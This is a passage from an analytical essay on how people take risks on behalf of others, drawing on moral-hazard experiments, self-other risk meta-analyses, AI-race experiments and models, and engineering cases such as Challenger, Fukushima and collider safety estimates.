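Moral-hazard theory suggests that people will take less care when nobody can tell whether a loss came from carelessness or chance. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer tested this with a version of the experiment that involved no chance, in which each cent spent reduced the group's losses by exactly two cents. A selfish student would again have spent nothing, but students spent 42% of the maximum. That was less than when a loss could be bad luck, so uncertainty seems to have made students more careful in this experiment.

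They showed less restraint as the rounds went on. On the researchers' trend lines, students who shared losses spent about 6 cents less on prevention in the first round than students who bore their own, and about 22 cents less in the tenth. The proportion who spent nothing rose from 10% to 30%, while the proportion who spent the full 50 cents fell from 33% to 11%. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer note a similar change among American savings institutions after they became insured.

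Part of the decline occurred because students spent less after the other members of their group had suffered losses. After a loss of their own they spent more, even though they had paid only a quarter of it. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer interpret this as social responsibility. It could also be a habit of reacting to bad outcomes, since students reacted even more strongly when they bore the whole loss.

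The experiment probably overstates how much people hold back for the sake of strangers. The students were exposed to one another's choices and stayed in the same groups for all ten rounds, so each could hope that being careful would encourage the others to be careful too. People who live near a dangerous plant cannot give its owners this reason to be careful.

The comparison with theory is also a problem because even students who bore their own losses didn't behave as the theory predicts. Some of the spending in the shared version may therefore reflect habit or confusion. A better comparison is with people who bear a quarter of the loss while nobody bears the rest, as under Bosch-Rosa and colleagues' No Matches rule. By that measure, conscience reduces investment much less. With stated odds, limited liability alone raised investment by 13.6 points, and the presence of a stranger reduced that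 increase by about 2 points, or roughly a sixth.

Cavalcanti, Fleming and Leibbrandt (2022), in *Risk externalities and gender*, also found restraint. Both men and women were less willing to take risks that harmed others. This restraint is compatible with moral hazard, because they may still take more risk than they would if they bore the whole loss.

### Small stakes and even odds

The stakes in these experiments were between €1.50 and €9 a person, and most of the participants were students. Andersson and colleagues' varied sample makes it less likely that moral hazard is limited to students. The small stakes are a harder problem. A large profit would be more tempting than a few euros, but causing a serious injury should also weigh more on the conscience than losing someone a few euros. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

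A bigger gap is that the odds in the laboratory differ from those of the disasters the theory is meant to explain. In DeMarzo and colleagues' theory, the manager risks a rare catastrophe. In Bosch-Rosa and colleagues' experiment, the investment failed half the time, and eight of the ten grids had between 185 and 215 red dots, close to an even split.

Optimism of 4 percentage points can't carry over directly to a disaster with a 1% chance, because the estimate would fall below zero, though it might carry over in proportion. Raising the estimated chance of success from 45% to 49% lowers the odds of failure by about 15%. The same proportional change would turn a 1% risk into about 0.85%, which would hardly affect most decisions. But investors were most optimistic when the evidence was unclear, and the evidence about rare disasters is often much less clear than a grid of dots. Someone with almost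 no data could convince themselves that a 1% risk is only 0.1% without contradicting anything they have seen.

Experience is also less likely to correct them. In Füllbrunn and Neugebauer's game, students spent more on prevention after a loss of their own, and losses were common enough to remind them regularly. But a decider who runs a 1% risk each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without an accident. Meanwhile the profits arrive every year, and if the decider wants to believe the risk is low, nothing contradicts that belief.

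## The case that circumstances matter more than any general attitude

Students were more cautious for a friend than for themselves when a choice involved danger, but less cautious when it involved romance. Money managers were careful with clients' savings until they received a share of the profits. Some researchers conclude from results like these that people have no general attitude to risks borne by others. They expect the same person to be careful or bold depending on what the decision is about, how it is worded and whether the person has a rival.

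If circumstances matter more than any general attitude, boldness and caution for others should roughly cancel out across many kinds of decision, and someone who is careful for others in one task should not be reliably careful in the next. Eriksen and colleagues found that only 3% of their students leaned the same way in all three tasks, although imprecise tasks would also make people look inconsistent. Most of the other evidence concerns averages across people rather than the consistency of individuals.

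### Romance, money and medicine

Batteux and colleagues pooled 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found an average self-other difference of 0.009 standard deviations, with a margin of error from about −0.09 to 0.11, where positive numbers mean more risk for the other person. On average, people took about as much risk for others as for themselves, but the difference varied by topic.

| Subject of the decision | Comparisons | Average effect | Margin of error |
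|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 9 | +0.55 | 0.29 to 0.82 |
| Money | 54 | +0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Medicine | 15 | −0.27 | −0.43 to −0.11 |

In relationship dilemmas, the average person choosing for someone else took more risk than about 71% of people choosing for themselves, but in medical dilemmas, the average person choosing for someone else took less risk than about 61% of them.

Among studies of the same subject, the results varied no more than we would expect by chance, which fits the idea that subject explained most of the disagreement. The money studies agreed more closely than we would expect by chance, which suggests that their margins of error are too wide. If so, the analysis could have missed real differences among them.

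All the relationship studies used or adapted scenarios from a single earlier paper, so the effect of 0.55 may not hold as well for romance in general. The effect also seems to depend on the stakes. In a later paper, Batteux and colleagues note that people took more risk for others in minor relationship decisions but not in important ones.

Whether the other person was a stranger or someone close made no clear difference. After allowing for the other features of the studies, Batteux and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.06, well within the margin of error. They conclude that in medical decisions people are more careful for someone close than for a stranger, but their results don't support this. The effect was slightly larger for strangers (−0.32) than for close relationships (−0.26), and the figure for strangers was not statistically significant because it came from only four comparisons.

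### Why the averages point in different directions

Three teams have averaged the results of these studies, and they disagree even about the direction of the effect. Atanasov's abstract, in Marginal Revolution, gives an average effect of 0.15 toward caution. Batteux and colleagues found almost exactly zero. Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* found a slight lean toward risk, which Mayiwar reports as 0.10.

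Differences in the mix of studies could produce all three answers. If the effects in the table above are correct, a collection with equal numbers of relationship, money and medical comparisons would average 0.10 toward risk, while one with 58% medical comparisons and the rest about money would average 0.15 toward caution. Batteux and colleagues' collection was mostly money decisions, and its average was close to the average for money.

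The teams collected different studies. Batteux and colleagues say that an earlier meta-analysis, apparently Atanasov's, covered only research from before 2012 and so missed much of the literature. They also included choices but not advice, which would exclude physicians' recommendations to patients.

Polman and Wu's average of 0.10 lies within the margin of error of Batteux and colleagues' average, so the two don't really conflict. When Batteux and colleagues applied a standard correction for unpublished results, their average became 0.09 toward caution, although they doubt that missing studies affected their result. If the direction of an average depends on choices like these, the average is a poor guide to what a particular decider will do.

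### Sure gains and sure losses

Wording also mattered. When the choice was between a certain loss and a gamble that might avoid it, people gambled less for others than for themselves, with an effect of −0.26. When the choice was between possible gains, there was no overall difference. In the money studies alone, people tended to take more risk for others when choosing between gains, with an effect of 0.16, although this could be chance.

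Batteux and colleagues expected this pattern because of the *risk-as-feelings hypothesis*, which holds that people choose between risks partly by how the options make them feel. People choosing for themselves are drawn to a sure gain and dread a sure loss, so they gamble too little over gains and too much over losses. People choosing for someone else feel both emotions less strongly, so they should gamble more over gains and less over losses.

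Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame*, tested this with 57 students in Shanghai. The students repeatedly chose between a guaranteed 5 yuan and a gamble with the same average payoff, such as a one-in-five chance of 25 yuan. In other rounds, they chose between a guaranteed loss of 5 yuan and a gamble with the same average loss. They made half their choices for a stranger they would never meet.

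When choosing between gains, students took the gamble 42% of the time for themselves and 47% for the stranger. When choosing between losses, they took it 64% of the time for themselves and 55% for the stranger. The two options always had the same average payoff, so someone indifferent to risk would have had no reason to prefer either. In both cases, the choices for strangers were closer to an even split, as the hypothesis predicts.

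A second experiment, with 82 students, added choices made for a close friend. When facing losses, students gambled most for themselves, less for the friend and least for the stranger. When facing gains, they treated the friend like themselves. Social distance therefore made people more careful with losses and bolder with gains, which is hard to describe as either concern for strangers or indifference to them.

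Other researchers have not consistently found the same pattern. The table includes *Do we become more cautious for others when large amounts of money*, a later experiment by Batteux and colleagues with larger sums, and *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk*, which predicted that blame would matter more than feelings.

| Research | Gains: risk for others | Losses: risk for others |
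|---|---|---|
| Batteux and colleagues, pooled money studies | Slightly more, possibly by chance | Less |
| Zhang and colleagues | More | Less |
| Batteux and colleagues, larger sums | More | No difference |
| *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* | Less | No difference |

Part of the trouble is that "losses" can mean either possible losses in a bet or a certain loss that people can gamble to escape. Most people turn down an even chance of winning $30 or losing $20, although it gains $5 on average, because they feel the loss more strongly than the gain. Economists call this *loss aversion*. If people are less loss averse when choosing for others, they should accept more such bets for them. But they should also be more willing to accept a certain loss for others instead of gambling to escape it, which means taking less risk.

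*Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, by Andersson, Holm and colleagues, reports a large paid experiment with people drawn at random from the Danish population. Participants made the same choices for others as for themselves when no loss was possible, but took more risk for others when one was. Atanasov found the opposite effect, with the possibility of loss making people more careful for others. Medical studies may account for some of the difference, since a possible death is unlike a possible loss of money.

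Even the way people learn the odds can matter. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, found that people choosing between gains were more careful for others when they learned the odds from experience. When the researchers also described the odds, the extra caution disappeared.

### Four tests with working professionals

The long list of relevant circumstances is also a weakness of the view, because with enough of them to choose from, researchers can explain almost any result afterwards. The view would be more convincing if researchers could use it to predict, before running an experiment, who will be bold and who will be careful.

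Mayiwar's four experiments come close to that test. He registered his hypotheses and methods in advance and recruited 1,337 Norwegian professionals and other employees. Each read an imaginary problem with a safe plan and a risky one. Some decided for themselves and others for a client or colleague. Everyone answered once with the outcomes framed as gains and once with them framed as losses, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the safe plan) to 9 (strongly prefer the risky one). According to Mayiwar, Polman and Wu had found effects of −0.66 to −0.78 in similar high-stakes scenarios, so there was reason to expect a large difference.

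| Participants and problem | For self | For other | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 271 financial advisers, pensions | 3.45 | 3.19 | 3.16 | 3.48 |
| 237 local government staff, layoffs | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.30 | 4.70 |
| 239 hospital staff, layoffs | 4.28 | 4.27 | 4.11 | 4.44 |
| 590 employees and leaders, salaries | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.28 | 3.61 |

None of the differences between choices for oneself and for someone else was statistically significant. The wording changed people's answers in every experiment.

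Wording had a small effect, with a shift of only about 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations between frames. Mayiwar could detect it because the same people answered in both frames, whereas he had to compare different people to measure the self-other difference. Any one of the experiments could therefore have missed a self-other difference that small. Together, they had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 and would easily have detected one of 0.7, but his combined analysis found no difference.

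The financial advisers were a partial exception. When Mayiwar looked at which plan they picked, instead of how strongly they preferred it, they chose the risky plan less often for clients than for themselves. They also said they relied less on intuition. He suggests their training may be responsible, since Norway introduced a certification scheme for financial advisers in 2009. The advisers also decided for clients, while the other participants decided for colleagues. Mayiwar had not planned this analysis, so the result needs replication.

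Mayiwar's results support the claim that people have no general attitude to other people's risks. They give less support to the claim that researchers know which circumstances matter, because high-stakes scenarios were expected to produce a strong difference but didn't in his experiments.

### What happens when the sums grow

Nearly all the money studies that Batteux and colleagues pooled involved small amounts, whereas many medical studies asked people to imagine life-and-death decisions. People might therefore be careful in medicine because the decisions are important. If so, large sums of money should make them careful too.

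In their later paper, Batteux and colleagues first asked 120 people to choose between certain amounts and gambles with the same average outcome, both for themselves and for a stranger. Half considered sums of £5 to £100, and the other half £50,000 to £1 million. No money changed hands. Participants chose the gamble 29% of the time for themselves and 34% of the time for the stranger, but the difference appeared only in choices about gains. Larger sums did not make them more careful for the stranger.

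A second experiment, with 276 people, used some real choices and smaller amounts. Batteux and colleagues combined the two experiments and found that people took 0.27 standard deviations more risk for strangers when the sums were larger, but showed no difference when the sums were smaller. Greater responsibility for money had, if anything, the opposite effect from the one the researchers expected.

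That still differs greatly from real decisions about large sums. The largest amounts in the second experiment were £50, and nobody could receive a bonus above £15. When people only imagine trying to win a million pounds for a stranger, they don't have to face that stranger if the gamble fails.

A more basic limit is that the averages mostly measure how people choose for others and provide little evidence about how they shift risk onto others. Füllbrunn and Luhan's managers showed that the average effect can be near zero when people have nothing to gain, even if they take much more risk once they can profit from it.

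The averages also include few decisions affecting groups, which made up only 5 of the 78 comparisons. Batteux and colleagues could not test whether having to answer for a choice changes what people choose, because too few studies varied this.

### An experimental race

A rival can change someone's decision even when the possible gain and loss stay the same, because waiting may mean losing the gain to the rival. Earlier contest experiments found that people often take more risk when it could improve their rank, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the prize. In *Risking Other People's Money*, Andersson and colleagues found that rivalry also encouraged people to take risks with others' money.

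In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as two companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more per round.

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each additional round had a 20% chance of being the last. The average race lasted nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end received 100 points, and in a tie each player received 50.

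Unsafe moves raised a player's chance of a setback, which could wipe out the earnings of anyone who won or tied. The chance equaled the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

The table shows what a player would earn on average over nine rounds if neither side ever changed its approach.

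| Player | Rival | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At the two higher risk levels, the players do much better if both stay safe. But a player whose rival is always unsafe earns more by being unsafe too, even with a 90% chance of losing everything, because the loser of the race earns almost nothing.

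Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main hypotheses, and both failed. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but detected no difference. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured before the race, to predict their choices, but it didn't. They later added the 10% group to test a prediction that lower risk would produce a clearer contrast.

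The rules may help explain why the first hypothesis failed. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player can win with one Unsafe move in nine rounds, which carries a risk of about 7% when the maximum is 60% and 10% when the maximum is 90%. Players could largely control their own risk, so the maximum may have mattered less to them than it seems.

### Matching a rival and catching up

The researchers then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 players for patterns they had not planned to test. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's last move. Among players who were level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

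The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risk. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's opening move. A lead did not have the same restraining effect after a player's own Unsafe move.

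These patterns don't show what caused the players' choices. A player usually falls behind because the rival has played less safely, so it's hard to separate the wish to catch up from the wish to retaliate. Some players may also have been bolder from the start, since those who opened with Unsafe tended to choose it again later. Because everyone had a rival, the experiment can't show how much risk the same people would have taken without one.

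The experiment's most important limit as evidence about decisions affecting strangers is that no stranger was in danger. The setback cost only the player who had been unsafe, so the experiment shows how people gamble with their own earnings to keep up with a competitor. Players who will risk their own money for that reason may well risk other people's, but they might also hold back when a stranger could be hurt.

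### Why a firm might join a race it wishes nobody had started

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study a race that could harm outsiders. Several firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

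In the model, a firm may race even when it expects to be worse off if it wins. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so staying out offers little protection.

In a simplified example, the firm that builds AGI gains 100 if all goes well, but every firm loses 300 if there is a catastrophe, which has a 40% chance of happening. The builder would lose 60 on average, so a firm acting alone would not build it.

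Now suppose a rival will build AGI anyway. A firm that stays out faces a 40% chance of losing 300, an average loss of 120. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, its average loss falls to 90. Joining is the better choice, although both firms would be better off if neither built it. The firm would join even if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 48%.

In the earlier arithmetic, a decider could remove the risk by turning down the project, but dropping out of a race leaves most of the risk in place. The decider therefore weighs only the *extra* risk it creates by taking part. As a result, a firm may accept a dangerous project even if a disaster would badly hurt it. It can do so without being callous or overoptimistic, and it may sincerely wish that everyone would stop.

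The same reasoning suggests that a believable promise to slow down could help. In the model, if one firm convincingly commits to spending more on safety, its rivals have less reason to hurry. Players in the experimental race also tended to respond to what their rivals did, although following a rival's last move is much simpler than weighing the risk of a catastrophe.

Rivalry can make firms delay a risky release as well as rush it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can release an AI system immediately or test it first. The first to release gains more market share, and a firm pays for only part of any harm it causes. But a release also reveals whether the technology is safe, and if the two systems are similar, the rival learns this without taking the risk. Each firm may therefore wait for the other to go first.

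Choi and colleagues also consider a firm with no competitor. Its interests match society's when its share of the possible harm equals its share of the benefits (g = s in the earlier arithmetic). If the firm has a rival, the advantage of being first can lead both to release too early, even if the law sets each firm's liability at exactly the right level.

The effect of competition between two firms depends partly on how dangerous their technology is. If it is fairly likely to be safe, both firms may release it too soon because each wants to be first. If it is riskier, they may release too little because each hopes to learn from the other's experience. If it is dangerous enough, neither releases it immediately, whether or not they compete.

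## Whether decision-makers misjudge the odds: engineering and physics

The firms in these models know how likely a catastrophe is, but real decision-makers have to estimate it. When they run a risk that is too large for the people exposed to it, they may have misjudged the odds, or known them and gone ahead anyway.

A decider who misjudges the odds and one who bears too little of the loss can make the same choice. Take the project from the earlier arithmetic, with a gain of 100 and a loss of 900, and suppose the true chance of disaster is 20%, twice the joint limit. A decider who keeps the whole gain and bears the whole loss will go ahead if they believe the chance is 9%. A decider who knows it is 20% and keeps the whole gain but bears only 40% of the loss will also go ahead, because their limit is about 22%. Better information would stop the mistaken decider but not the informed one, who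 would stop only if they had to bear more of the loss.

Engineering and physics are good places to look for the difference, because people in these fields often write down their estimates before anything goes wrong.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

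The estimates for the main engines alone show that engineers also disagreed with one another:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Engineers at Rocketdyne, the engine's manufacturer, were much more optimistic than the outside consultant. This fits the laboratory evidence of motivated belief, but the engineers may also have known things about the engine that the consultant didn't.

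The shuttle's record gave little support to managers' estimate of the risk. It had flown 24 times without a fatal accident, but if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Officials also treated O-ring damage as evidence of safety. Hot gas had burned into the rings on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three." Feynman compared this to claiming a safety factor of three for a bridge whose beam had cracked a third of the way through under a normal load, when the beam should not have cracked at all.

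Feynman suggested that the managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, argues that NASA and its contractor sincerely believed the risk was acceptable and did not knowingly break their rules to save time or money. Each time engineers found unexpected damage to the O-rings, they studied it, judged it tolerable and flew again. The damage they had accepted then became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. In her account, nobody had to decide to accept a large risk, because the group reached that point through small decisions that each seemed reasonable.

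Vaughan's account explains the years before the accident better than the night before it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, opposed launching because the morning was forecast to be cold. Okuyama (2026) recounts in *TEPCO and its governance* that a senior executive then asked the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Vaughan points out that the engineers had too little data to prove that cold made the joint dangerous, and that NASA's culture required such proof. But the managers had heard the warning, so by then they could not have been simply unaware of the danger.

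### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's northeast coast. The water flooded generators, batteries and pumps, and three reactor cores melted. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), said the next year that its employees could not have imagined such an event. But the company had calculated a similar flood in 2008. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) lists its successive estimates:

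| Date | Basis | Estimated wave height |
|---|---|---|
| Original permits | 1960 earthquake in Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Possible magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 m, flooding to 15.7 m |
| 2008 | Model of a tsunami in the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2009 | Civil engineers' method with newer data | 6.1 m |

The plant stood on ground 10 meters above sea level. The flood in 2011 reached 15.5 meters.

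After seeing the 15.7-meter figure, TEPCO's civil engineers began planning a seawall and a breakwater. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, then second in command of the nuclear division, decided instead to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the question, and to keep the old design height until it finished. One of the engineers' managers later testified that he "lost heart." Another saw the decision as "buying time." Muto's decision left the water level unsettled, and when the engineers proposed a joint team in 2009, a manager in another group told them that manufacturers couldn't plan without a settled level.

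The managers seem to have disbelieved the figure without much reason. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the department's second in command, told prosecutors that he had felt "a strong sense of discomfort" with it and thought that preparing for such a flood was unrealistic. Okuyama reports that he admitted having no particular scientific grounds. His superior, Masao Yoshida, called himself "almost an amateur" in the subject. Yoshida was in charge of the plant when the tsunami came, so he bore some of the risk he had helped to leave in place.

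TEPCO told the National Research Council that no one had recorded a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, that official bodies did not expect a large tsunami to start there, and that the source of the ancient tsunami was still uncertain. The company had raised seawater pumps in response to the 2002 and 2009 estimates, and had built an earthquake-resistant emergency center after an earthquake hit another of its plants in 2007. These steps count against plain indifference to safety, but the estimates TEPCO acted on called for modest work. When another estimate called for a seawall, it asked for more research. It could also have sealed doorways or moved generators and batteries higher while it waited.

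Other evidence suggests that people at TEPCO knew how much such findings mattered. On March 3, 2011, TEPCO staff asked a ministry to change a draft report that described repeated huge tsunamis along part of that coast, saying they feared others would misuse the wording. Five days later, a revised draft included a statement that there was too little data to tell whether such earthquakes had recurred. The regulator's head of earthquake safety said he first saw the high estimates on March 7, four days before the disaster.

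Japanese judges have drawn opposite conclusions about the executives. In 2022 a court ordered four of them to pay 13.32 trillion yen, or about $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). According to AP, the court said they had failed to take the utmost precautions despite knowing the risk. The Tokyo High Court reversed the ruling in June 2025, finding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). Both sides accept that the 2008 estimate existed, but they dispute how much evidence an executive needs before an alarming estimate requires action.

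### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, physicists developing the atomic bomb asked whether an explosion might start a chain reaction in the air and destroy all life on Earth. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. If nitrogen nuclei fused in very hot air, they would release energy that could heat the surrounding air and make more nuclei fuse. But hot air also radiates energy, so the reaction could spread only if it produced energy faster than the air radiated it away.

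The physicists assumed that nitrogen reacts much more readily than they thought likely, and still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at extremely high temperatures, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. Only a bomb far larger than any then planned could have reached those temperatures, and a further kind of energy loss would have widened the margin. The report also said that the argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed more work.

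It gave no probability of disaster. The famous figure of "three in a million" comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 magazine interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes the exchange, in which Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

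Kent, a physicist, could not see how anyone could have calculated such a number. In 2000, through an intermediary, he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the original problem. Bethe thought Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large." But Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that Compton did give the figure and considered a risk of that size borderline acceptable.

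About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent found no sign that the interview caused any controversy. As for the test itself, Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists already believed ignition was impossible when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it. If so, they had good reason to go ahead, and the three-in-a-million figure that made them seem reckless came later.

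### Small probabilities at the colliders

Physicists faced a similar question around 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that its collisions could create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical particle that might convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind until it consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen. They also had evidence from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or any noticeable number of stars.

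Arnon Dar and colleagues used evidence from stars to calculate that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below one in 50 million, which they called a "safe and stringent upper bound." Kent multiplied this bound by the six billion people then alive and found that it allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment known to kill that many people.

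Dar's group also said the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. But a risk of one in 50 million every ten years adds up to about a 63% chance of disaster over that time. Wit Busza and colleagues, who argued from the survival of the Moon, at first said a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error." After Kent criticized their reassuring descriptions, they withdrew them and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, but they still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. Kent knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek new approval based on the revised paper.

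The leader of the safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The figure of 120 is an upper limit on what the evidence allows, not a prediction, and Kent himself says the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. But he argues that a bound can reassure the public only if a risk that high would be acceptable.

The physicists would have died along with everyone else, but a one in 50 million risk is tiny for one person. Kent compares it to an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. A purely selfish physicist could therefore accept it without much thought. The risk becomes serious only when multiplied by billions of other people, and the early safety papers left that step out. This was a mistake about how much a small probability matters, which people can make in good faith and with a correct estimate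 of the odds.

### When the argument is less certain than its answer

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identify a different problem with such estimates. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A a sound argument. P(X|A) then means the chance of X if A is true, and the full chance is

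P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The second part of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that its argument is flawed.

A flaw rate of one in a thousand is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Dar's strangelet argument needed around 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that it failed somewhere. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the cosmic ray argument. People can only observe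 a universe in which their own planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and still found a very low risk.

Experts have also made mistakes when the stakes were obvious. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

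The weak point in the formula is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. A machine can be safe even if the proof of its safety is flawed. If that chance were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw would add almost nothing to the estimated risk. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows what value to use for colliders. Their argument shows that a safety report alone can't support a figure like one in a billion, but it doesn't show that the real risk is one in a million.

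It could also seem to forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, because there is no plausible mechanism by which either would.

The practical remedy is to use several independent arguments, since all of them would have to fail for the conclusion to lose its support. A 2008 study of CERN's Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. The study added that if they didn't evaporate, dangerous ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Even so, one of its authors later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Human reasoning is not reliable enough to justify a number that small.

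The same formula applies to Challenger. If NASA's managers had allowed even a 1% chance that the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, that alone would have added a risk of 1 in 10,000, ten times their official figure.

### How industries decide what is acceptable

Even with an accurate estimate of a risk, people must still decide whether it is worth running. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer which risks are acceptable from those society already tolerated. He compared death rates and benefits for activities such as flying, driving and hunting, and concluded that people accept voluntary risks roughly a thousand times greater than imposed ones.

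Starr's method assumes that people are content with the risks they live with. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies. The participants considered most of the current risks too high. They would accept more risk from more beneficial activities, as Starr had argued, but their answers also depended on how familiar and how dreaded a hazard was. Although the sample was small and unrepresentative, the study gives good reason not to treat a risk as acceptable merely because people put up with it, especially if they don't know the odds or can't refuse.

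Regulators often set numerical limits instead. In aviation, the usual target for any single failure that would cause a catastrophic crash is about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators based this on past accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which is one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had around a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided that rate among them.

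In 1986, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal that an accident at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Kent describes British rules for nuclear waste sites that required the yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed to be below one in 100,000, and to be reduced further until it fell below one in a million. Such an accident might kill about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, the same standard would allow a yearly chance of catastrophe of about one in a million billion, which is about two million times lower than Dar's bound.

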